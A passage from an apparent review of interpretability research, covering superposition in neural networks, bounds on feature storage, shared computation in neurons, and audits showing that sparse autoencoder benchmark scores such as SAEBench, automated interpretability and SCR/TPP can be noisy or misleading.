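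The comparison is fairer than the earlier one, but it covers only part of the model. The attention layers worked normally throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The task is also easy and built from templates. Bushnaq and colleagues' test with "The princess lost" is another reason for caution, because a circuit that works when everything else is at its average can fail when other parts become active.

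Arora and colleagues also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' study of state capitals. They found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. This reproduced one of the best-known results from cross-layer transcoders without training a transcoder. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a project of about 20 hours on Gemma 2 2B, also supports reading neurons directly. It first selected the neurons with the largest effects on the output, and many of those had stable, recognisable roles even though the full set of neurons was too dense to interpret.

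Neurons may prove useful in practice even if most of them respond to more than one feature. Shone and Dunlap have also tried using them for safety tasks such as detecting harmful text.

### Training networks to have readable neurons

Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became more legible as a side effect of changes meant to improve learning. Other researchers have changed networks on purpose. In 2022 polysemantic neurons seemed to be the main obstacle to understanding MLP layers, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to reduce the mixing with a new activation function, described in *Softmax Linear Units* on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. For a layer whose neurons have the totals $x$, it is

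$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax function turns the totals into positive shares that add up to 1, with most going to the large totals. Each neuron's output is its total multiplied by its share. If four neurons each have a total of 1, every output is 0.25. If one has a total of 4 and the others have 0, that neuron's output is about 3.8. Spreading the same combined total over several neurons therefore makes a feature much weaker, which favors keeping it in one neuron during training.

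In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models. However, to keep the model's performance, the researchers had to rescale the activations after this step, which can make small activations large again. They suspected that the network still stored some features in superposition, spread thinly over many neurons where they were harder to notice. Anthropic later abandoned this approach and turned to dictionaries.

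A more recent approach limits the connections instead of the activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained so that almost all their weights are zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which limits how much it can combine unrelated features and lets a person trace its connections by hand.

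The team looked for the smallest circuit in a model that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task used two neurons in the first MLP layer, one that detected any quotation mark and one that distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head later in the model found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string.

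Circuits this simple are rare in ordinary models, but making the weights sparser to obtain them also made the models less capable. Larger models gave a better balance between capability and legibility, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. The team also trained sparse models linked to existing dense ones, hoping to explain models already in use, but had only preliminary results.

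## Do trained networks pack unrelated features together?

People who disagree about superposition in trained networks are often arguing about different claims. One is that feature directions overlap in the residual stream. Another is that single neurons help compute several unrelated features. A third is that a network uses more features than a layer has dimensions, which is how *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses the term "superposition".

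A layer that uses more features than it has dimensions must have some overlapping directions, but otherwise the claims are independent. The directions for "French" and "Spanish" might overlap even in a layer with more dimensions than features, because the two languages are related. Neurons can mix features whose directions are at right angles, as in the rotated pair described earlier. And every neuron could represent a single feature while the neurons' output vectors overlap in the residual stream. Cammarata's audits of neurons therefore provide little evidence about the residual stream.

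### How many features a layer can store

The Welch bound gives the least overlap that a set of directions can have. If $n$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, and $n$ is larger than $m$, then at least one pair satisfies

$$|W_i \cdot W_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For 40,960 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is $\sqrt{36{,}864 / (4{,}096 \times 40{,}959)} \approx 0.015$, which allows ten features per dimension with very little overlap between any two. Random directions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, close to the bound, although the worst of the 840 million pairs would overlap by about 0.1.

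Small overlaps can still add up, so a layer that works well on typical inputs can fail badly on the worst ones. Suppose 50 features are active with strength 1, and we read one other feature by taking the dot product with its direction. If each overlap has size 0.016 and a random sign, the errors mostly cancel and total about $\sqrt{50} \times 0.016 \approx 0.11$. If all the overlaps are positive, the errors total about 0.8, and an absent feature looks almost fully active.

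This explains why the number of dimensions needed for a guarantee grows with the square of the number of active features. With $k$ active features and random directions in $m$ dimensions, the typical error is about $\sqrt{k/m}$, so an error of 0.1 with 50 active features requires about 5,000 dimensions. If the interference from every feature has the same sign, the error is about $k/\sqrt{m}$, and keeping it below 0.1 requires about 250,000 dimensions.

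A cleverer arrangement can't avoid the square. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, considered a separate linear readout for each feature and required every readout to be accurate whenever at most $k$ features are active. They proved that the necessary number of dimensions lies between

$$c\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C\,k^2 \log n$$

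where $c$ and $C$ depend on the permitted error. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width. Squaring the total number of features only doubles the upper bound, so a layer can still store exponentially many features if few are active at once.

A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions to recover $k$ active features out of $n$, provided the directions are suitable. So few are enough because the activation doesn't have to carry much information. Identifying which 50 of 40,960 features are active takes about 550 bits, or roughly a seventh of a bit per dimension.

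The lower bound was hard to prove because a network can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. For example, two features stored along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ overlap by 0.6, but reading them with $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1.25)$ recovers both exactly, since $b_1 \cdot a_2 = 0$ and $b_2 \cdot a_1 = 0$. Garg and colleagues constructed large sets of features that all point in nearly the same direction and remain readable, though the vectors have to be long. Interference therefore depends on the products $b_i \cdot a_j$, and two features can be stored in heavily overlapping directions without interfering.

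In the proof, these products form a matrix of rank at most $m$. But a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere has high rank, so if $m$ is too small, every large subset of features must contain a pair with noticeable interference. Counting such pairs shows that some readout picks up interference from at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these push the readout in the same direction, and an input with $k$ of those features and no others active makes it wrong.

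Adding an offset and a ReLU to each readout doesn't improve the scaling either. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, a ReLU raised the explained variance from 50% to about 99%, but that score was an average over inputs on which the two features were almost never active together. The theorem requires the readouts to be accurate on every input.

The quadratic requirement may hardly affect language models, because they only have to do well on the text they are given. A more practical limit is that the next layer has a fixed number of neurons, each with one linear readout (two in a gated neuron). Garg and colleagues note that the layer therefore can't simply extract an exponential number of features one by one. The bounds allow a great deal of superposition in storage, but they don't show how much a trained model uses.

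### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from stored ones. To recognise the phrase "social security", for example, it needs to detect that "social" and "security" occur together, which is a logical AND. Giving each possible pair of features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for just 1,000 features.

Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can share this work. As Shi and colleagues describe the construction, each neuron connects to a random set $S$ of features that are either 0 or 1, and computes

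$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f_i - 1\Big)$$

Each neuron stays off unless at least two of the features connected to it are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, we average all the neurons connected to both. If there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to any given feature with probability 0.05, about 25 neurons connect to both features. The average readings are as follows.

| Active features | Correct answer | Average reading |
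|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.05 |

The small errors come from neurons that also happen to be connected to feature 3 or 4. Each neuron has about 50 inputs, which form about 1,225 pairs, most of them unrelated. A list of the texts that activate one neuron would look impossible to interpret, even though the layer's output is accurate enough to use.

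Hänni and colleagues proved that one such layer can make every pairwise AND readable with a number of neurons that grows only as the eighth power of $\log n$. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. These guarantees are for extremely large $n$. With a million features, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for a real layer. The proof also uses hand-designed weights and doesn't show that training would find them.

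Using the results in further layers is harder because the small errors build up. Hänni and colleagues add a layer after each computing layer to reduce these errors, which doubles the depth. They only sketch the proof for these deeper networks.

Also in 2024, Adler and Shavit found a limit on this kind of sharing. They considered an architecture that must be able to output any list of $n'$ ANDs, in any order, depending on its parameters. A list of $n'$ items has $n'!$ possible orders, so the parameters need at least about $n' \log_2 n'$ bits to specify one. For a million ANDs, $\log_2(n'!)$ is about 18.5 million bits. A network made of a single square matrix with 4 bits per parameter would need a width of about 2,150 to hold them.

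That is far more than storing the answers would require, since the width needed for storage grows only with $\log n'$. But it still leaves 465 outputs per neuron. The bound rules out computing exponentially many features in a layer, but it allows each neuron to help compute many features. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes within a modest factor of the limit when at most two inputs are active. Its layers can be stacked without accumulating errors.

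Their bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list. A trained model computes only one function, which might have a much shorter description. For example, the construction by Hänni and colleagues always computes the same complete set of pairs, and it can use fewer neurons than the bound seems to require.

Facts probably have few such shortcuts, because you can't infer which sport a person plays from their name. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models store $F$ facts in roughly $F \log F$ parameters, which is close to the theoretical optimum. It also derives weights that achieve this rate without any training.

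A language model can know more facts than it has neurons without its neurons mixing unrelated concepts, although the number of facts is often used to argue that they do. The number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, and one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,000 weights. A neuron can contribute to many facts that have something in common, which fits what Shone and Dunlap found when they traced facts through that model.

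### The compressed-computation dispute

Whether training produces shared computation is a separate question, and small experiments show how easy it is to get the answer wrong. Shi and colleagues review three papers on it that share a senior author. In the first, from 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. A simple solution is to give each of 50 features its own neuron and ignore the other 50. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this solution, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

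*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* offers another explanation. The network had a residual connection, and a fixed random matrix stored the 100 features along overlapping directions. A little of each feature therefore leaked into the outputs for the others. The task was mathematically the same as training a plain network to produce

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf$$

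where the matrix $M$ describes the leakage. The second term is linear, so a network can lower its loss by fitting part of it, without computing any additional ReLUs.

When the researchers removed $M$, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that had trained with it. As they increased the strength of the mixing, the advantage grew up to a point and then shrank. The neurons' directions lay mostly among the 50 directions in which $M$ is largest. These results are strong evidence that the mixing caused the gain, though the full mechanism is still unclear. A solution built by hand from $M$ reproduced the general pattern but did not match the trained network's loss. The curves also come from single training runs.

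In a 2026 study, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss used higher powers of the error, the network spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features in all ten training runs at each power.

To see why the power matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that ignoring a feature gives an error of 1 and that sharing the neurons leaves an error of 0.75 on every feature.

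| Solution | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 features exact, 50 ignored | 50 | 50 |
| All 100 features share neurons | 56 | 32 |

Squared error favours ignoring half the features, while the fourth power penalises large errors so heavily that sharing wins.

In the network trained on the fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this encoding by moving one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons of another. The strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tried. Replacing all the weights with an approximation that has three adjustable numbers raised the loss by only 13%. Sharing neurons did make the network's outputs too weak, by about 19% on average.

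I would expect this to be real computation in superposition by any reasonable definition.

But this shared computation appeared only under an unusual loss, and language models are trained on neither squared nor fourth-power error. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues did learn to share its neurons, so the task and the architecture seem to matter as well. These experiments show that ordinary training can find shared computation, and that a lower loss than expected is poor evidence that training has found it.

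### Compound words in early layers

The best-known evidence from language models comes from sparse probes, which try to detect a property from a few neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that each fire on many unrelated phrases. A few of these neurons together could identify a compound word such as "social security".

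Combining neurons works because their false alarms differ. Suppose three neurons all fire on "social security", and each also fires on 1% of other phrases. If the false alarms are independent, all three fire together on only one other phrase in a million. A later neuron can detect "social security" by adding the three activations and subtracting an offset large enough to keep it off unless all three are active.

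In toy models, neurons that share features tend to have large input weights and negative offsets. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers, and inferred that those layers use much more superposition than the rest. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to be dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. Proving that these neurons respond to nothing else would require checking every other property, and the researchers didn't claim to have proved it.

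The evidence from compound words is less conclusive than it looks, because a compound word is an AND of its parts. Hänni and colleagues showed that pairwise ANDs can be read even from a layer with random weights, so a successful probe may detect something the model never learned to compute. This explanation is less likely for Gurnee and colleagues' probes, which used few neurons, because readouts from a random layer average over many. Running the same probes on a network with shuffled weights would show how much of the result comes from training. It would also help to show that later layers read the combination, a test that Cammarata says the car feature in InceptionV1 failed.

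The results from the middle layers agree fairly well with more recent work by Arora and colleagues, who found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE latents. So perhaps the early layers of a language model, which have to recognise a huge number of rare phrases, are the most promising place to look for mixed neurons.

### Loss and width

If features interfere in the residual stream, a wider stream should reduce the interference by a predictable amount. In 2025, Liu and colleagues calculated this reduction for a toy model that stores all the features in evenly spread directions. The average squared overlap between two such directions is $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, so they expected the loss to fall in proportion to $1/m$, and it did in their simulations.

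They then compared language models of different widths $m$ and found that loss fell as $m^{-0.91}$, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width would divide the loss by 2 according to the theory and by about 1.9 according to this fit. That is a good match for such a simple model, and the prediction was derived from geometry rather than fitted to the data.

But a matching exponent does not identify the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison treats tokens as the features and examines the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token. Overlap is unavoidable there because a typical vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The measurements provide little evidence about features in the middle of the network. The toy model also gives a different exponent if feature frequencies fall steeply enough from common to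 rare, although the token frequencies that Liu and colleagues measured were in the range where $1/m$ should hold.

A stronger test would be to change the overlap while keeping the width fixed and see whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. For example, a penalty added during training could push directions apart or together.

### Compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons

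In November 2026, Linsefors set out the view that well-trained transformers close to full capacity compress only the residual stream. The claim is bold because the theory predicts the most sharing in full networks, whereas a network with room to spare has no need to compress anything.

One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, while the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions to carry information from every layer.

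Another reason is noise. A neuron that reads from a compressed residual stream already receives some interference. If it also shares its own activation among unrelated features, its output contains both sources of error. A network could use extra layers to clean up the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. The construction by Hänni and colleagues gives an idea of how many layers this could take, because it doubles the depth of the network.

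Her remaining evidence, the low count of live MLP subcomponents from parameter decomposition, is weaker. The count left out subcomponents active less than about once in a million tokens, but superposition should be most common among very rare features. The decomposition also lost some of the model's ability, and part of that loss may come from rare mechanisms it missed.

Existing results raise some difficulties for Linsefors's argument. The early-layer neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described seem to be a direct counterexample, unless their unrelated phrases turn out to have something in common. The network trained on the fourth-power loss also shows that neurons can share features and still produce usable outputs. But that network had only one layer, and Linsefors's argument about noise is mainly about many compressed layers in sequence.

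Her position fits most of the evidence from larger models. It would explain why Shone and Dunlap seldom saw a neuron contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and why *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found so many meaningless connections through the residual stream. But both results are compatible with some sharing among neurons, especially for rare features, and nobody has measured how much sharing there is.

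### What would settle the question

To test for harmful overlap in the residual stream, researchers need to know both which direction stores a feature and how later layers read it. They could then strengthen one feature and measure how much the readings of unrelated features change. The angle between two stored directions isn't enough, since the features in the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$ overlap by 0.6 but don't interfere at all.

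One could test this for neurons by training the same network several times from different random starts. If a network combines unrelated features merely because they seldom occur together, many pairings would be about equally good, so the pairings should differ between runs. If Cammarata is right that neurons extend to related things, the same kinds of combination should recur. Features can also share a neuron by chance even when the network has room to separate them, so the test should include networks of several widths. It should also cover weak activations and rare texts, and check whether later layers use each of the neuron's supposed roles.

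Counting features is the hardest of these measurements. Shi and colleagues propose a packing degree, which is the number of overlapping features that one decoder can read to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would mean the layer holds more readable features than dimensions. For the two features stored as $f_1 - f_2$, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder but 0 with a linear decoder and a strict standard of accuracy, because neither feature is then readable. Anyone reporting such a count therefore has to state which decoder they assume, ideally one the network itself could use.

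A test for superposition also has to avoid counting combinations of features as separate features. Suppose a layer has ten directions for colours and ten for shapes, and each reads 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. A probe can detect red circles by checking whether the readings for "red" and "circle" add up to more than 1.5. Probes can detect all 100 coloured shapes this way, but the layer stores only 20 features, each with its own dimension.

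*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sparse autoencoders to measure the degree of superposition. This makes the measurement possible in real networks, but the result depends on whether the autoencoders' latents match the network's features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests a way to check the underlying assumption. It proves that if a sparse set of features describes a sufficiently rich range of activations, that set is "rigid", which should leave little freedom to choose a different one. Good methods with different starting points should then find much the same features.

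Even a reliable count of directions might not give the number of features. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may have little to do with how the model processes ordinary text. But if models do use a direction's strength in this way, one direction could represent several features, and a layer could hold more features than dimensions without any two directions overlapping.

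## What counts as finding a feature, and what the scores measure

Anyone who wants to count a network's features has to decide when they have found one. A probe might detect French text from the activations, and an intervention might make the model answer in Spanish instead of French. Researchers would call either result evidence of a "French feature", but they support different claims.

### Six claims about a feature

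Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims. Those lower in the table generally explain more.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the property | A decoder predicts the property better than a guess made without the activations |
| Researchers can read the property accurately | A decoder of a stated type recovers its value to a stated accuracy |
| The learned direction is the feature's own | The direction matches the true one, apart from sign and scale |
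| The reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The network behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction |
| The feature affects behaviour | Removing or strengthening it changes the output by the claimed route |
| The explanation predicts new behaviour | It correctly forecasts experiments that played no part in building it |

When researchers replaced Texas with California, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is a good example of the last kind of evidence because the two-step explanation predicted that answer.

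A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose two features are always active together with equal strength, so every activation is a multiple of the sum of their directions, $(1, 1)$. A decoder can read both strengths exactly, but we couldn't determine the two directions from any amount of data. They could be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, or $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0)$.

A correct direction is not enough for an intervention to work either. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features whose directions closely matched those in a dictionary. Some of the matching latents were inactive whenever their feature was present, so switching them off could not change anything. This happened for 2 of the features in a well-trained dictionary and for up to 17 in a degraded one. Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2's output, and these could preserve that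 output while changing how later layers computed it.

The claim about directions is the hardest to test because nobody knows the true directions in a language model. Most published scores are therefore evidence for the other claims, but people often read them as evidence for the claim about directions.

### Variance explained and L0

Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their mean $\bar h$:

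$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

This score has more than one definition. Some software calculates the ratio for each token and averages the results, which gives more weight to tokens near the mean. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The formula above gives about 90%, and the average of the ratios gives 70%.

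Variance is also a poor guide to what the network uses. The standard GPT-2 dictionary had 593 latents for a region of activation space that the model barely used, and the J-lens swaps worked mainly through a component with only 6 to 7% of a concept's variance.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Most other scores depend on it, so comparisons are fair only between dictionaries with a similar L0, though L0 itself doesn't measure quality. The choice of L0 also affects which directions the SAE learns. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that an SAE with too few active latents merges features that tend to occur together, while one with too many learns other meaningless mixtures.

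### Why loss recovered can flatter

Loss recovered measures how much of a model's ability to predict text survives when the reconstruction replaces the activations. Let $H$ be the model's normal loss, $H_{\text{rec}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_{\text{zero}}$ its loss when the activations are set to zero. The score is

$$\frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H}$$

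With invented but plausible losses of 2 for the original model, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero, the score is 95%. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys almost everything the model has computed, so nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. A loss of 3, which would be typical of a much weaker model, would still score 90%.

Replacing the activations with their average usually raises the loss less than zeroing them does. If the loss with averaged activations were 7, the same dictionary would score 90% instead of 95%. Researchers use both versions, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

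Alternatively, researchers can express the damage as lost training compute. They fit a curve of loss against compute for similar models, then look up how much compute would give a loss of $H_{\text{rec}}$. Suppose loss is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute. A rise in loss from 2 to 2.5 is a factor of 1.25, and $1.25^{20} \approx 87$, so the damaged model performs like one trained with about 1% of the compute. Because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute, the GPT-4 dictionary could recover 98.2% of the loss and still leave the model equivalent to one with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) uses the 10% figure to illustrate how much inserting reconstructions degrades a model.

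I think lost compute is the less misleading of the two measures, but it takes a lot of compute to measure and is sensitive to the fitted curve. If loss fell with the tenth root of compute, the answer in the example would be about 11% instead of 1%. Researchers studying a single model may have no comparable models to fit a curve to.

### Scores based on concepts

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a language model, given only a latent's description, can predict which new passages will activate that latent. Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights showed that a latent can score well without reflecting anything the network learned.

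Sparse probing applies the sparse probes described earlier to latents instead of neurons. If a probe that uses only one latent accurately detects a concept such as positive sentiment, that latent tracks the concept well. However, among tens of thousands of latents, one may track a concept by chance.

### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected these scores in *SAEBench*, a standard set of eight evaluations. They trained more than 200 SAEs on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using seven designs, three dictionary sizes and a range of sparsities. Five of the evaluations cover loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption and how well an SAE can remove knowledge of biology from a model. The other three test whether a dictionary separates different concepts.

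RAVEL tests how well researchers can edit individual facts in a model. Researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others alone.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, if every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier for profession will also learn gender. Researchers then zero the latents most associated with gender and measure how much better the classifier distinguishes the professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe per class. When researchers zero the latents for one class, only that class's probe should get worse.

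The evaluations ranked the designs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on five of the eight evaluations with 40 to 200 active latents, although they were average at reconstruction for a given sparsity. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka SAEs. Someone comparing reconstruction alone would have chosen a different design and missed that larger dictionaries can worsen absorption.

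Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's scores into one. They also report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks, so a high rank in SAEBench doesn't mean that an SAE is the best method for a task.

### An audit of the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests whether six of these evaluations measure quality and can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin, also a co-author of SAEBench, first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, so any variation in its score was noise.

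If $s$ is the standard deviation over five runs, two single scores have to differ by about $3.93s$ before we can be 95% confident that the difference is real. The factor is $2.78 \times \sqrt 2$, where $2.78$ allows for having only five runs and $\sqrt 2$ allows for noise in both scores.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
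| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a single run could separate them.

Even a score with low noise may not reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between versions by more than chance could explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including sparse probing with one latent on the original five datasets, a different version scored best for each random start. Rankings by different scores agreed moderately when the SAEs had very different designs, with a correlation of 0.44, but hardly at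 all when the SAEs were similar, with a correlation of 0.08. Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ by similarly small changes, so many reported improvements may be due to chance.

To check whether the scores are valid, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions. With one latent, the sparse probing score for single features tracked reasonably well how closely the learned directions matched the true ones (rank correlation 0.70). But with 16 latents, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, even though the average match between directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score could no longer separate mediocre dictionaries from good ones.

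SCR and TPP failed more seriously. Chanin built an ideal SAE that used 4,096 of the true directions and always gave their exact strengths. With ten latents removed, a usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the ideal one, even though the test used only features that the ideal SAE contained. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. On Gemma 2 2B, both SCR and TPP fell during training at that setting. Chanin recommends against using either score.

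This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five evaluations on which they led. They still lead on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, though the audit did not cover absorption. The synthetic tests could not cover RAVEL or automated interpretability, since both need a real language model or real text. A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing, and controls can check for this.

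### Dictionaries with random parts

If a score measures what an SAE has learned, it should drop sharply when part of the SAE cannot learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with a decoder frozen at random directions, with a frozen random encoder, or with decoder directions that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The other parts trained normally.

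These controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Their latents had descriptions such as "words expressing kindness". On sparse probing with one latent, the controls scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On RAVEL, the controls scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

But no single control achieved all of these scores. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

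| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

One control equalled the trained SAE on RAVEL but was clearly worse at probing. The control that came closest at probing was much worse on RAVEL. Across all their layers and models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL, so it overstates the result to say the controls matched the trained SAE. However, the 0.03 gap in probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is smaller than the difference Chanin considers reliable from a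 single run, though these scores average three runs. Researchers have also argued for new designs on the basis of smaller gaps.

The control with the loosely constrained decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has essentially no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. If $r$ is its starting direction and $w$ is a feature at right angles to it, the latent can learn

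$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,w$$

This latent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the latent has learned a lot about the feature. The frozen decoder is a cleaner control, although its encoder can still learn when to activate each latent. I take the results as strong evidence that automated interpretability and probing with one latent are poor tests of whether an SAE has found the right directions. They are much weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say that their criticism is of the evaluations.

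### True directions in synthetic data

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a direction as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all directions were active equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions (3 of the 3,200 for BatchTopK).

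The space has about as many dimensions as the rule of thumb for sparse recovery requires, $k \log(n/k)$, which gives $20 \ln(160) \approx 102$. The task was still possible, since TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues think the fixed number of active latents left TopK with fewer other ways to reconstruct the activations.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. This is worrying for safety work, because the features of interest may be rare. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions came as close to its trained version as the other designs' frozen versions came to theirs.

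### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, especially in the larger models, automated interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained model. When they kept the trained weights but replaced the token embeddings with random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

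This is probably because text itself has a sparse structure. For example, a random network can pass on the information that the current token is "file", and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve this structure or add to it, but they do not establish which.

The entropy of each latent's activations over different tokens did distinguish trained models from random ones. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if latents there represent more abstract things, but tended to stay low in random models. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since a latent that responds equally to eight unrelated words also scores 3 bits, but it is easy to compute and would reveal a dictionary whose latents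 mostly respond to single tokens.

Loss recovered can't serve as a test here. A random model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes little difference.

### Chess boards and known answers

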